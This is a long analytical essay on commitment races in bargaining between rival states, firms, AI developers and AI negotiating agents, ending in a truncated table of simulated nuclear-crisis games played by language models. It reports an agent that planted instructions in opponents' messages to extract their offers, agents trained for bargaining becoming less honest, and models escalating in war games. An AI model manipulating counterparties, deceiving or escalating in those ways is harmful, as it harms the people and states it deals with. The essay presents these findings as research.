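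√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units,

a fiftieth of what the deal offers.

The gain comes entirely from this attitude to risk. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no point in the deal. Most governments probably care far more about avoiding ruin than about doubling an enormous fortune, but one that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible might not.

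As the odds become more lopsided, the leader asks for more. If the leader wins with probability p, its gamble is worth 10,000ᵖ units and the other side's 10,000¹⁻ᵖ.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Most the other could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 92% | about 4,800 | about 2 | about 5,200 |
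| 99% | about 9,100 | about 1.1 | about 900 |

As long as the winner is uncertain, some deal is better for both sides, but an even split becomes impossible once the leader's chance of winning passes about 92%. A side that is certain to win has no reason to share, because it has nothing to insure against. Forethought compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which nobody will do after the lightning has struck.

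Forethought assumes that the two powers agree on the odds, but in its example a deal is still possible when they disagree considerably. If each side believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 units, and both demands could still be met. At 95%, each would want about 6,310, and together they would want more than the total available. A government that privately thinks it is about to pull ahead also has a reason to stall, although on average the gains from a deal shrink with waiting.

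The table contains a less comfortable result. At even odds, either side would accept anything from 100 to 9,900 units, so nearly everything remains to be bargained over, and there is a deadline. Suppose that a side which commits first gets its demand, that without commitments they split evenly, and that if both commit the talks fail and each is left with a gamble worth 100. Committing to 6,000 then pays if the chance that the other side also commits is below

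log(6,000/5,000) / [log(6,000/5,000) + log(4,000/100)] ≈ 4.7%.

For a demand of 9,000, the threshold is about 20%, because the other side would lose so little by also holding firm. An early deal would remove one cause of war, but negotiating it could set off a race.

### Would the winner keep its word?

If rival states sign a deal while unsure who will pull ahead, it has to hold after they find out. Forethought concedes that sanctions and a damaged reputation won't stop a party from defecting once it is confident that defecting would get it nearly everything.

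The risk aversion that makes the deal attractive also gives states some reason to keep it. For a state that holds 5,000 units, seizing all 10,000 would be a modest improvement, while falling to 1 would be a disaster, so it should break the deal only if it is more than about 92% sure of success. The deal may therefore hold unless one state gains a decisive advantage, in which case it will probably fail.

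Forethought describes several ways of keeping the parties honest:

- They could grow in step, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to win outright, and each could answer a small breach with a small retaliation. This requires that each can observe the other's capabilities, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care about the future.
- They could sign for a limited period, perhaps covering only the resources they expect to use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had a provision for review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica would turn out to be worth.
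- Each could give AI systems the authority to retaliate, or even to damage its own side if it cheats.
- They could build an impartial enforcer together, or merge so many functions that neither could easily manage alone, as members of the European Union have done with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

Each has an obvious weakness. Growing in step fails if one side can prepare a breakthrough in secret. A fixed-term deal gives both parties a reason to race for a strong position before it expires, and the stronger party will dictate the next deal. An AI system meant to punish its own government reassures the other government only if that government can check that the system would do so. A joint enforcer would be the most powerful force in the world, so whoever captured it would win everything. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems might be much harder to capture than a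 human army. It is unsure about enforcement as a whole, but more hopeful than not.

A more modest deal looks easier to keep. If the two powers agree only that the winner will leave the loser 500 of the 10,000 units, each faces an even gamble between 9,500 and 500. That is as good as a guaranteed √(9,500 × 500), or about 2,180 units, whereas the gamble without a deal was worth 100. Promising the loser 5% makes the gamble more than twenty times as valuable to each side, and a winner that breaks the promise gains only 500 more units. Even a small reason to keep its word, such as a domestic law or a dislike of cruelty, might be enough. This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility, but the general point should hold for any government that fears ruin much more than it wants total victory.

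One argument against signing so early is that governments would be giving up enormous resources before they understood what they could do with them, or had thought much about what they wanted. Forethought distinguishes regretting the loss of a fair bet, which is unavoidable, from later discovering that the bet was foolish given what the parties knew. For early deals in general, it suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away and adding clauses that void an agreement if a future AI model judges it to have been badly conceived. Between great powers, though, such a clause would give the side that has pulled ahead a respectable excuse to leave the agreement.

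Rival states that wait until they are wiser to make a deal may no longer need each other by then. Forethought considers deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the least tractable.

### What keeps relations between states repeated

The rising state in the worked example broke its promise because the declining one had nothing left to withhold. If the declining state could cut off trade worth more than a third of a unit a year to its rival, the rival's promise to give it a third would become credible. Most states have many such ties. They trade, belong to alliances whose other members notice how they treat their partners, and need one another's consent in international bodies.

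These ties restrain a rising state only while it needs other states' consent to get what the ties provide. A state with a complete decisive strategic advantage could take the goods it used to buy. It might also ignore what third countries thought, because none of them could stop or punish it. A bargain struck just before one state gains such an advantage is therefore close to one-shot, even if the two states have traded for two hundred years.

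A partial lead leaves plenty of room for later dealings. A state might lead in cyber operations and weapons design but still depend on others for minerals, markets or shipping. Its rivals might also keep nuclear weapons that it couldn't reliably destroy. Much of the disagreement about whether AI makes relations between states one-shot is about how complete a lead could become.

Inspection also keeps bargaining between rivals repeated rather than one-shot, if it is quick enough. In Fearon's 1998 example, an agreement on even terms survived although cheating could stay hidden for almost ten years, because the victim could still punish the cheater afterwards. If a state could go from first breach to dominance in six months, inspectors would have to catch the breach early enough for others to respond before the six months were up.

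When a conflict can escalate through many small steps, such as protests, sanctions and limited cyberattacks, each step is a round in which the parties learn how determined the other is and can still turn back. A capability that lets one side skip to the last step removes those rounds.

### The Cold War as a test

The United States had a strong motive for preventive war after 1945. It alone had atomic weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually get them. But it didn't attack, either before the Soviet test of 1949 or in the 1950s while it led in thermonuclear weapons. The simple model, with its threshold of seven percentage points, would have predicted an attack.

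The prospect of heavy losses is one likely reason Washington did not start a preventive war. The early American arsenal was small, Soviet armies stood in the middle of Europe, and a war would have been terrible even for the winner. In the model, losses above 4 out of 10 rule out a preventive war. Washington also misjudged how soon the shift would come, and a democracy that had just finished one world war had little desire to start another. The case counts against any claim that expected power shifts usually lead to war, but less against the claim that they are dangerous, since the outcome of one rivalry doesn't show how much luck was involved.

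Later the superpowers turned their rivalry into a long series of dealings. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they set up a direct communications link. The SALT and START treaties then limited their nuclear arsenals, using satellites and, under START, on-site inspections to check compliance. This arrangement resembles Forethought's proposal for growing in step. Each side could see roughly what the other had, and no likely breach would have let either side win immediately.

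The Soviet collapse is perhaps the most encouraging historical case. As the Soviet Union declined, it lost its allies and then broke apart without starting a major war to prevent it. It kept thousands of nuclear weapons throughout, so its leaders didn't have to trust the United States with their physical survival. In the model's terms, they lost a great deal, but the value of their later bargaining position never came near zero.

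Peace between the superpowers therefore depended on neither being able to disarm the other. If AI doesn't change that, today's rivalry should look much like the Cold War, with long standoffs, slow treaties and much waste. If a government came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI could find its submarines or disable its missiles before launch, the Cold War would be a poor guide and the worked example a better one.

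### Where US–China talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have lately been meeting unusually often. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their governments have set up a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, and have extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

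In September, the US and China explored a proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, their leaders agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

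Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance this dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The summit produced two further announcements. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported in late November that neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had earlier insisted that regulation would help China to win. KJZZ's *Trump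 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives an even vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi calls for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control.

An alert channel would help most with the false alarms described above. If a runaway AI system attacked a Chinese network from American servers, a prompt call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as sabotage by Washington. Shared testing methods could also give both governments a better idea of who is ahead, and by how much. Military contacts help in the same way. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communications in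 Washington and another in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea, both in November. It also reports slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents.

The measures announced so far do not change the expected shift in power. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. A declining state can't rely on this kind of assurance, even if it is sincere, because a later and stronger government could ignore it.

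Meanwhile both countries are trying to win the AI competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent said after the meeting that the military understanding had no bearing on the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that broke the trade truce could expect tariffs in reply, but neither has said how it would respond to a breach of the military AI understanding.

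## Rival firms and markets of AI agents

Commercial bargaining rarely meets the conditions for a disastrous commitment race, even when software does the bargaining. One of several reasons is that courts make the consequences of breaking a contract more predictable, because the other side can sue. Software already does some commercial bargaining. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that Walmart uses an automated platform to negotiate with more suppliers than its staff could deal with one by one.

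Several of the conditions are common in business. Rival firms can hurt each other, they keep their plans secret, managers can restrict their own future choices, and everyone wants a better price. But business mostly lacks irrecoverable losses and a low continuation value. A firm that fails to agree with a supplier usually loses only the profit from that deal. If it goes bankrupt, limited liability protects its owners' other wealth, and other firms can employ its staff and use its factories. Most firms also make many deals, often with the same partners, and no single deal is worth more than the rest combined, so the restraint inequality favours moderation.

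Courts enforce promises, so a firm that expects to become weaker can sign a long contract now, a remedy that a declining state lacks. Courts also limit the damage from rash promises, because bankruptcy law can release a firm from debts it can't pay.

Outside options limit both what a party can gain by committing to a hard demand and what it loses in a clash. In the opening section's example, two parties divided 100 and got nothing if they clashed. Suppose instead that each could earn 45 by dealing with someone else. Neither will accept less than that, so the most either can demand is about 55. If both demand 55, the deal fails and each earns 45 elsewhere, 5 less than from an even split. Firms with good alternatives therefore have little reason to avoid hard demands and may clash often, but each clash does little harm.

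This protection depends on agents looking at their alternatives, because an agent that takes the first offer it gets is in much the same position as one with no alternatives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. In tests of timing, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third's share of wins was usually near zero. When customers' agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with the least affected model and by 65% with one of the others.

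Commitment races occur between firms, and economists have studied one since Heinrich von Stackelberg's work in 1934. Suppose two firms can produce at no cost, and the price is 100 minus the number of units they make between them. If they choose at the same time, each makes about 33 units and earns about 1,111. If one visibly builds capacity for 50 and is sure to use it, the other earns the most by making 25, so the first earns 1,250 and the second 625. But if both commit to 50, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Committing earns more on average as long as the chance that the other firm will also commit is below about 18%. Unlike in a clash between states, customers get 100 units for free when both firms commit, and the firms can produce less the next year if they survive.

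### Agents that can change their names

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses an agent that earns a valuable reputation but can abandon its identity after misconduct. It builds on Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 work on how free name changes weaken reputation.

Participants in a market can distrust every newcomer, so that a cheat who returns under a new name has to earn trust again, but honest newcomers then have to earn it the same way. In the earlier example, where cooperation was worth 1 a round and the discount factor was 0.95, deterring a gain of 10 from cheating took fifteen rounds without cooperation. If every newcomer has to wait that long, an honest one loses 10.7 of the 20 units that immediate acceptance would have been worth.

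A deposit is cheaper for honest agents. If each agent puts up slightly more than 10 and forfeits it for misconduct, cheating is no longer profitable, and an honest agent eventually gets its money back. *Tempting the Agent* likewise supports financial penalties where reputation isn't enough. But somebody has to judge what counts as misconduct, and the deposit has to exceed the largest gain from cheating. This is practical in a market for used bicycles, but much less so for a deal worth most of a company.

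Friedman and Resnick also proposed an identifier that a trader could get for free but could never replace. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or firm behind the agent, because the owner could otherwise launch another copy of the program with a clean record. An owner with several identifiers could also let one get a bad record and keep using the rest. If the identifier were tied to the owner, a victim would know whom to sue as well as whom to avoid.

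Identifiers would also affect commitment. An agent that vows never to accept less than 60 isn't very convincing if its owner can replace it tomorrow with one that will accept 50. Disposable identities therefore make threats less credible, which removes one condition for a commitment race, though they also weaken restraint. Persistent identifiers would give cheats more to lose, but they would also let an agent build a reputation for stubbornness like the one the chain store used against its rivals.

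Stable identities deter bad behaviour only if other agents notice it and respond. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares one-shot and repeated markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, as a mechanic does. In the one-shot version, buyers often stayed away. In the repeated version, sellers lowered their prices and more buyers took part, but sellers still cheated often and got away with it because buyers reacted mostly to prices.

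*Diagon* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a market where AI agents posted jobs for one another and the posters could gain in the short run by underpaying. Over repeated trades, agents formed lasting pairs far more often than chance would predict, and those with better payment records tended to end up richer. The link between payment record and wealth is only a correlation, and more capable agents may be better both at judging work and at making money. Still, the results suggest that reputation can influence AI agents that keep track of it.

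### When small dealings add up

Small stakes are less reassuring if agents can make thousands of deals before anyone checks on them. Suppose an agent gains 0.01 each time it takes unfair advantage of a partner, and its relationship with that partner is worth 19. Doing so once isn't worth the risk, but if the agent can do it 5,000 times before the partner notices, it gains 50, which is more than the relationship is worth.

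The best-known case of fast automated trading going wrong is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) recount in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time, and that high-frequency traders, who use algorithms, played a major role. A five-second halt in futures trading helped to end the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The crash is relevant here only because it shows how quickly linked programs can turn ordinary transactions into a large loss. It was not a bargaining failure, because the programs had not committed to incompatible demands or failed to reach an available agreement.

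Small incentives can also do great damage, as in a game that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe. Two AI agents each supply part of a service at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus any bonus it earns. The agent that chooses the lower level gets a bonus of 4, and the two split it if they choose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on until both are at 0 and get 2 each. This happens even though undercutting earns an agent at most 1 more than matching the other. It would help if one agent could visibly commit to 7, because the other would then choose 6, giving the committed agent 6 and the other 10.

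Fast dealing could produce a large commitment failure if many agents made the same mistake. Suppose two firms' software handles 1,000 negotiations, each with a 4% chance of a clash, as in the opening section's example of well-informed agents. If the clashes are independent, about 40 negotiations fail. But if all the agents on each side run on one model and share its misjudgements, there could be a 4% chance that all 1,000 fail. Dealing with many counterparties offers little protection if the same few models bargain for all of them. A trading halt like the one in 2010 would at least give people time to change the agents' instructions.

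### AI developers as bargainers

AI developers are companies too, with contracts, shareholders and courts. But their position would be unusual if the first to reach some capability took most of the value. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the runner-up gets 5, and a supplier is selling enough computing power to raise one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The computing power is worth 9.5 to that developer if nobody else would buy it. If its rival would buy it instead, the developer's chance would fall to 40%, so it should be willing to pay up to 19. If the winner got 60 and the runner-up 45, it should be willing to pay at most 3.

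In a contest like this, a few large deals matter more than all the others. They might include a merger, an exclusive supply of chips or an agreement to slow down. A developer that expects to lose within two years also has little reason to protect its reputation for fair dealing. Talks about making systems compatible, by contrast, can resume with each new release.

It is uncertain whether AI development is such a contest. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the top model has recently kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so being first hasn't yet been decisive. That could change if a developer pulled away from its rivals, for example by automating its own research.

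Suppose two developers discuss a merger, and before the talks each board promises its shareholders 60% of the combined company. No deal can keep both promises. But each board can read the other's announcement, and shareholders can release their board from its promise, so the failure to agree is probably temporary. Data-centre contracts that a developer can't cancel are more binding. If two developers each order enough capacity to serve most of the market, they are in the same position as the two firms that both committed to 50 units.

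Courts may help least with agreements to slow down. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce, so a developer might be unable to enforce such a promise and might break the law by asking for it. The developers would then have too little power to commit. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss how players can prepare for a one-shot game by taking turns giving up options, as in nuclear disarmament. Each checks that the other has taken its step before taking the next. Developers could divide a slowdown into steps in the same way, so that neither risks much at any point, although a workable sequence doesn't always exist.

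Other people may also bear most of the losses when developers fail to agree. The opening section's formula counts only the committing party's own loss. If a developer would lose 10 in a clash and the public would lose 1,000, the developer's threshold for demanding 60 is about 17%. If the developer had to bear the public's loss as well, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Limited liability makes ordinary business failures survivable, but it can make developers take much bigger risks than the public would want.

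### Do assistants compete to commit first?

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Iason Gabriel, Hughes, Keeling, Dafoe and Gabriel foresee a possible "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants make. In their example, Rita and Robert ask their assistants to book dinner. She likes Japanese food, he likes Italian, and the town may have only one restaurant of each kind. Rita's assistant could book the sushi restaurant a split second before Robert's assistant acts, and then insist on the booking.

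The four argue that the assistants most successful for their users will be those that commit most quickly and firmly. Robert may come to trust Rita less without realising that her assistant is to blame. They worry more about elected representatives whose assistants divide public money between education and social care than about dinner. But they also expect benefits, because assistants could make promises that others can verify and could explore far more possible agreements than people can.

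Later experiments offer some support for the importance of speed. In Bansal and colleagues' market, businesses gained a great deal by replying first, but this was because customers' agents didn't wait for other proposals, not because the businesses had bound themselves.

The evidence on hard bargaining is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. The resulting 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over the prices of a table and a chair, a rental contract, and a job. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they made, but they reached fewer deals. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but did better overall because they reached more deals.

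One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its opponents text that they treated as an instruction, tricking them into revealing what they would offer. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall placing because the organisers scored satisfaction as well. In a real one-shot deal, leaving a bad impression might not have hurt it. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes one of the researchers, Jared Curhan, as adding that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to keep negotiating.

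In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of Claude spent a week in December 2025 trading real goods that belonged to 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, without asking the owners to approve any deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Telling an agent to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on whether it sold an item or, after allowing for the owner's asking price, on the sale price. It didn't help buyers pay less either.

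The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some people instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This makes reputation a weaker safeguard, since people who don't notice a bad bargain have no reason to avoid the agent that made it.

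*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which revise their estimates as evidence comes in, earned the most with aggressive proposals, even though others frequently rejected them.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained to gain more from bargaining in simulated sales became stronger bargainers but less honest. When the researchers trained the buyer and the seller together, sellers did well, but the two didn't settle on a cooperative midpoint, and their total gain was smaller than before training. Of these results, this one is the nearest to a commitment race, because a trained habit may be harder for an agent to abandon than an instruction. However, dishonesty may explain the loss better than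 rigid demands do.

The five market and negotiation experiments with the clearest designs differ in how closely they resemble one-shot bargaining:

| Experiment | Did agents meet repeatedly? | What was at stake | Could agents bind themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | No, each negotiation stood alone | Points, and prizes such as a training course | They could accept deals, and people fixed their instructions beforehand |
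| Bansal and colleagues | No, they did not learn from past dealings | Simulated money | They could make offers and pay, but not rule out a later offer |
| Anthropic | They shared a market for a week and could meet again | Real goods, at a median price of $12 | They could close deals without their owners' approval |
| *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* | Once in one version, repeatedly in another | Simulated earnings | Sellers could still cheat |
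| *Diagon* | Yes | Wealth within the market | Those who posted jobs could still underpay |

An agent that accepts a deal binds itself to an agreement, which is different from locking in a demand and proving to the other side that it has done so. The experiments therefore don't test the ability that Hughes and his co-authors expected assistants to compete on.

They also attached only small losses to failure, and larger losses discourage hard demands. An agent that bargains aggressively over a used chair may be choosing sensibly, and it might be far more careful in a negotiation that could ruin its owner.

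Some of the other behaviour looks more like error. An agent gains nothing by ignoring better offers or obeying instructions hidden in an opponent's message, and larger stakes alone wouldn't necessarily stop it from doing so. These experiments are therefore better evidence of the mistakes agents might make in high-stakes bargaining than of the risks they would choose to take. Bansal and colleagues have published their market's code and designed it so that others can add new actions, so researchers could study those risks more directly by adding an irrevocable demand. They could then vary both the loss from a clash and the time an agent needs to discover what its opponent has done.

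## What changes when AI agents hold the authority to bargain

In the experiments on commercial bargaining, people wrote their agents' instructions and then mostly let them negotiate without intervening. A government or company could keep far more control, or give up far more. How easily an AI system could draw its principal (the state, firm or person it acts for) into a commitment race depends on which decisions the principal delegates to it.

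### Three degrees of authority

| Arrangement | Who commits | How fast | Can the commitment be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and people decide | The people | As fast as people deliberate | As easily as any other promise or threat people make |
| AI negotiates and people can veto | The people, by approving the terms or by not objecting in time | When the review period ends | Freely until then, but afterwards only as the deal allows |
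| AI can bind its principal | The AI | Possibly within seconds | Only if the other side agrees or somebody breaks the mechanism |

The middle arrangement covers two rules. The first requires a person to approve the AI's terms before they become binding, while the second lets the terms take effect unless somebody objects. If the time for objections is short, the second rule is close to giving the AI full authority.

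The power to veto an automated system's decisions can give people little control over them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a case from the Iraq war in 2003, when an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. People often defer to machines even when they have longer to think, so an AI adviser whose recommendations nobody rejects may in effect be making the decisions.

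The person whose approval an AI needs may also be unreachable. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a scenario in which developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI would be unable to make even a change designed to limit the damage from further conflict. The Center suggests a narrow exception for such changes when it's impossible to consult a human. Any rule that requires approval needs to specify what the AI may do when nobody responds, and a provision that is too permissive or too strict could be disastrous.

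### Why a principal might give up its veto

A threat that would hurt whoever carries it out is hard to believe if a person can call it off at the last moment. Hammond and colleagues argue that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, and that this gives principals a reason to delegate them to AI agents.

Suppose the target of a threat would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if it refused and was punished. It should give in if it sees more than a 20% chance of being punished. If it thinks a human leader would call off the punishment nine times out of ten, it will refuse. If software controls the punishment and nobody can stop it, the target will give in. But an override that the leader would use only three times in four also leaves a 25% chance of punishment, which is enough to make the target give in. So even a principal that would never abolish human control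 would be tempted to weaken it.

The Soviet Union built something like this during the Cold War. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. The Soviet government kept it secret, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent, since a threat can influence only those who know about it. Automation may make a publicly known threat more convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because the automation reduced human control. Those experiments measured how people judge such threats, and a government might respond differently.

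Schelling's 1956 essay described two ways in which a negotiator can gain by using an agent. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visibly hard to change, or choose an agent with different incentives. A motorist does the second by leaving a dispute to an insurance company, which is more willing to go to court because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI agent could offer both advantages, with instructions that the other side can inspect and aims that the principal has chosen for the purpose.

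The economists John Vickers, in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in 1987, later worked out what happens when both sides do this. They studied owners who gain by telling their managers to pursue something other than profit. In the earlier example, the two firms each make about 33 units and earn about 1,111 if both managers maximise profit. If one owner publicly adds a bonus of 20 for every unit sold, and cuts the manager's salary to pay for it, that manager produces more, the rival's manager produces less, and the firms earn about 1,244 and 711 respectively. If both owners offer the bonus, each firm makes 40 units and earns 800.

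An owner in this example does better with the aggressive manager whatever the other owner does, because 1,244 is more than 1,111 and 800 is more than 711. In that respect it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the commitment race in the opening section resembled Chicken, in which a party that knows its rival has committed does better to hold back. The difference comes from how badly two tough delegates do against each other. In the opening section's example, two tough parties always clashed and got nothing, while a soft party facing a tough one still got 40. Suppose instead that two tough delegates agree on an even split of the 100 with probability x. Each principal then expects 50x, and wants a tough delegate even against another tough one if

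50x > 40,

or x > 80%. If they agree 90% of the time, both principals will appoint tough delegates and expect 45 each. Delegates that are only slightly stubborn could therefore spread to every negotiation, with each side knowing exactly what the other is doing.

The example of the two firms also shows that an owner gains by delegating only if the rival believes the owner can't interfere later. If one owner offers the best possible bonus and the other offers none, the first firm makes 50 units, the second makes 25, and the first earns 1,250. But once the second firm has settled on 25, the first owner could overrule the manager, make only 37.5 units and earn about 1,406. A rival who expects this has no reason to cut back to 25.

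Using an AI delegate may make it easier in some ways, and harder in others, to prove that a threat can't be called off. Auditors might be able to read the delegate's instructions, which they can't do with a manager's intentions. But the other side also has to be sure there is no hidden off-switch, and the principal has a strong incentive to keep one and deny it. If the principal hides a switch successfully, the other side believes the threat even though the principal can still call it off. A principal that has no switch but can't prove it risks having the threat carried out without gaining the leverage that a credible threat would provide.

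The same ability has peaceful uses. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI that commits to erasing private information after using it, which a human negotiator can't do. They also warn that this ability would help criminals. A hacker who could guarantee to restore a victim's files after payment would collect more ransoms.

### What a human veto prevents, and what it costs

A review period can keep two sides from unknowingly binding themselves to incompatible demands, but only if each can see what the other is considering. Suppose both AIs propose a demand of 60 on Monday, the demands become binding on Thursday after three days of human review, and each side takes a day to learn of the other's proposal. If the proposals are visible during the review, both sides can see the clash by Tuesday, and either can withdraw before Thursday. If the proposals stay secret until they become binding,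 neither side learns of the other's demand until Friday, and the review has only delayed the clash.

Seeing the clash coming doesn't settle who should withdraw. The people on each side may hold out, hoping the other side will give way, though they can at least talk.

The bigger difficulty is that one side may be slower than the other. If one side's AI can commit to a demand in seconds while the other side needs three days, the slower side will usually face a binding demand for 60 and have to settle for 40. It could avoid this by dropping its human review. Competition to commit first can therefore lead both governments to drop human review, even if both would prefer to keep it.

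People with a veto can make a negotiator less flexible. Schelling observed that a government whose legislature tightly binds its negotiators can hold a firmer position than one whose negotiators are free to compromise. An AI negotiating for a company could likewise truthfully tell its counterpart that the board will reject anything below 55. If the other company's board has the same rule, the two AIs can't reach a deal that both boards will accept.

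A veto can also make a peace deal less credible. In the earlier example of a power shift, a declining state would keep the peace if its rising rival handed over the current year's output and a third of every later year's. Suppose an AI makes these payments, but each year there is a 10% chance that the rising state's leaders will cancel them for good. The declining state would then need about 70% of each later year's output to make up for that risk. If the chance of cancellation is above about 17% a year, even a promise of all later output isn't enough. Larger payments would also give the leaders more reason to cancel. An AI that could pay without anyone's permission would solve the problem, if the declining state could be sure that nobody would switch the AI off.

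A veto that either principal can use alone weakens both threats and peace promises. A release that requires both principals to agree keeps the rising state bound to its payments, because the declining state would never agree to release it. But two principals whose AIs have locked in clashing demands would both want a release, and could then negotiate again. Hammond and colleagues call for research into AI agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. However, agents that expect a release after a clash may make bolder demands to begin with, a problem the Center on Long-Term Risk recognises in its own proposals for reducing the damage from conflict.

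### Reasons to refuse

Governments may still refuse to hand over their largest decisions, because an automatic threat can go off by mistake and the principal bears much of the damage. Suppose an automatic retaliation system would prevent an attack that otherwise has a 5% chance of happening each year and would do 100 units of damage. The system prevents an average of 5 units of damage a year. If a war started by a false alarm would do 1,000 units of damage, the system does more harm than good unless false alarms trigger it less than once every 200 years on average. Nobody could test a new system for long enough to know whether its false alarms are that rare.

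A principal also has to trust the delegate's aims. In the economic models, the owner sets the manager's incentives exactly, whereas a government using a commercial AI model would inherit the tendencies its developer trained into it. Those tendencies could make the model too soft for the government's purposes as easily as too hard, and they may change with the next version. Hammond and colleagues also warn that training a negotiating agent against too narrow a range of opponents can make it badly overconfident when it meets a new kind.

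In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But such limits concern the use of force, so they wouldn't stop a government from letting an AI impose sanctions automatically or lock in a claim to computing power. Hammond and colleagues note that a few agents' commitments could also trigger others in a complex network and do far more damage than anyone planned, and these limits wouldn't prevent that either. AI agents may be most likely to gain full authority through a series of modest delegations, each of which looks too small to need a person's approval.

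### Simulated crises with and without a deadline

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when given a leader's authority in fictional scenarios. Early results were discouraging. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

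Payne used newer models and gave them longer games. Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model chooses from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each also announces what it intends to do, but doesn't have to follow through. The side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a lead of 5 points wins the game.

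GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. The action levels use a scale, hidden from the models, on which 80 is a major conventional assault, 175 is moving tactical nuclear weapons forward and 450 is a limited nuclear strike.

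| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
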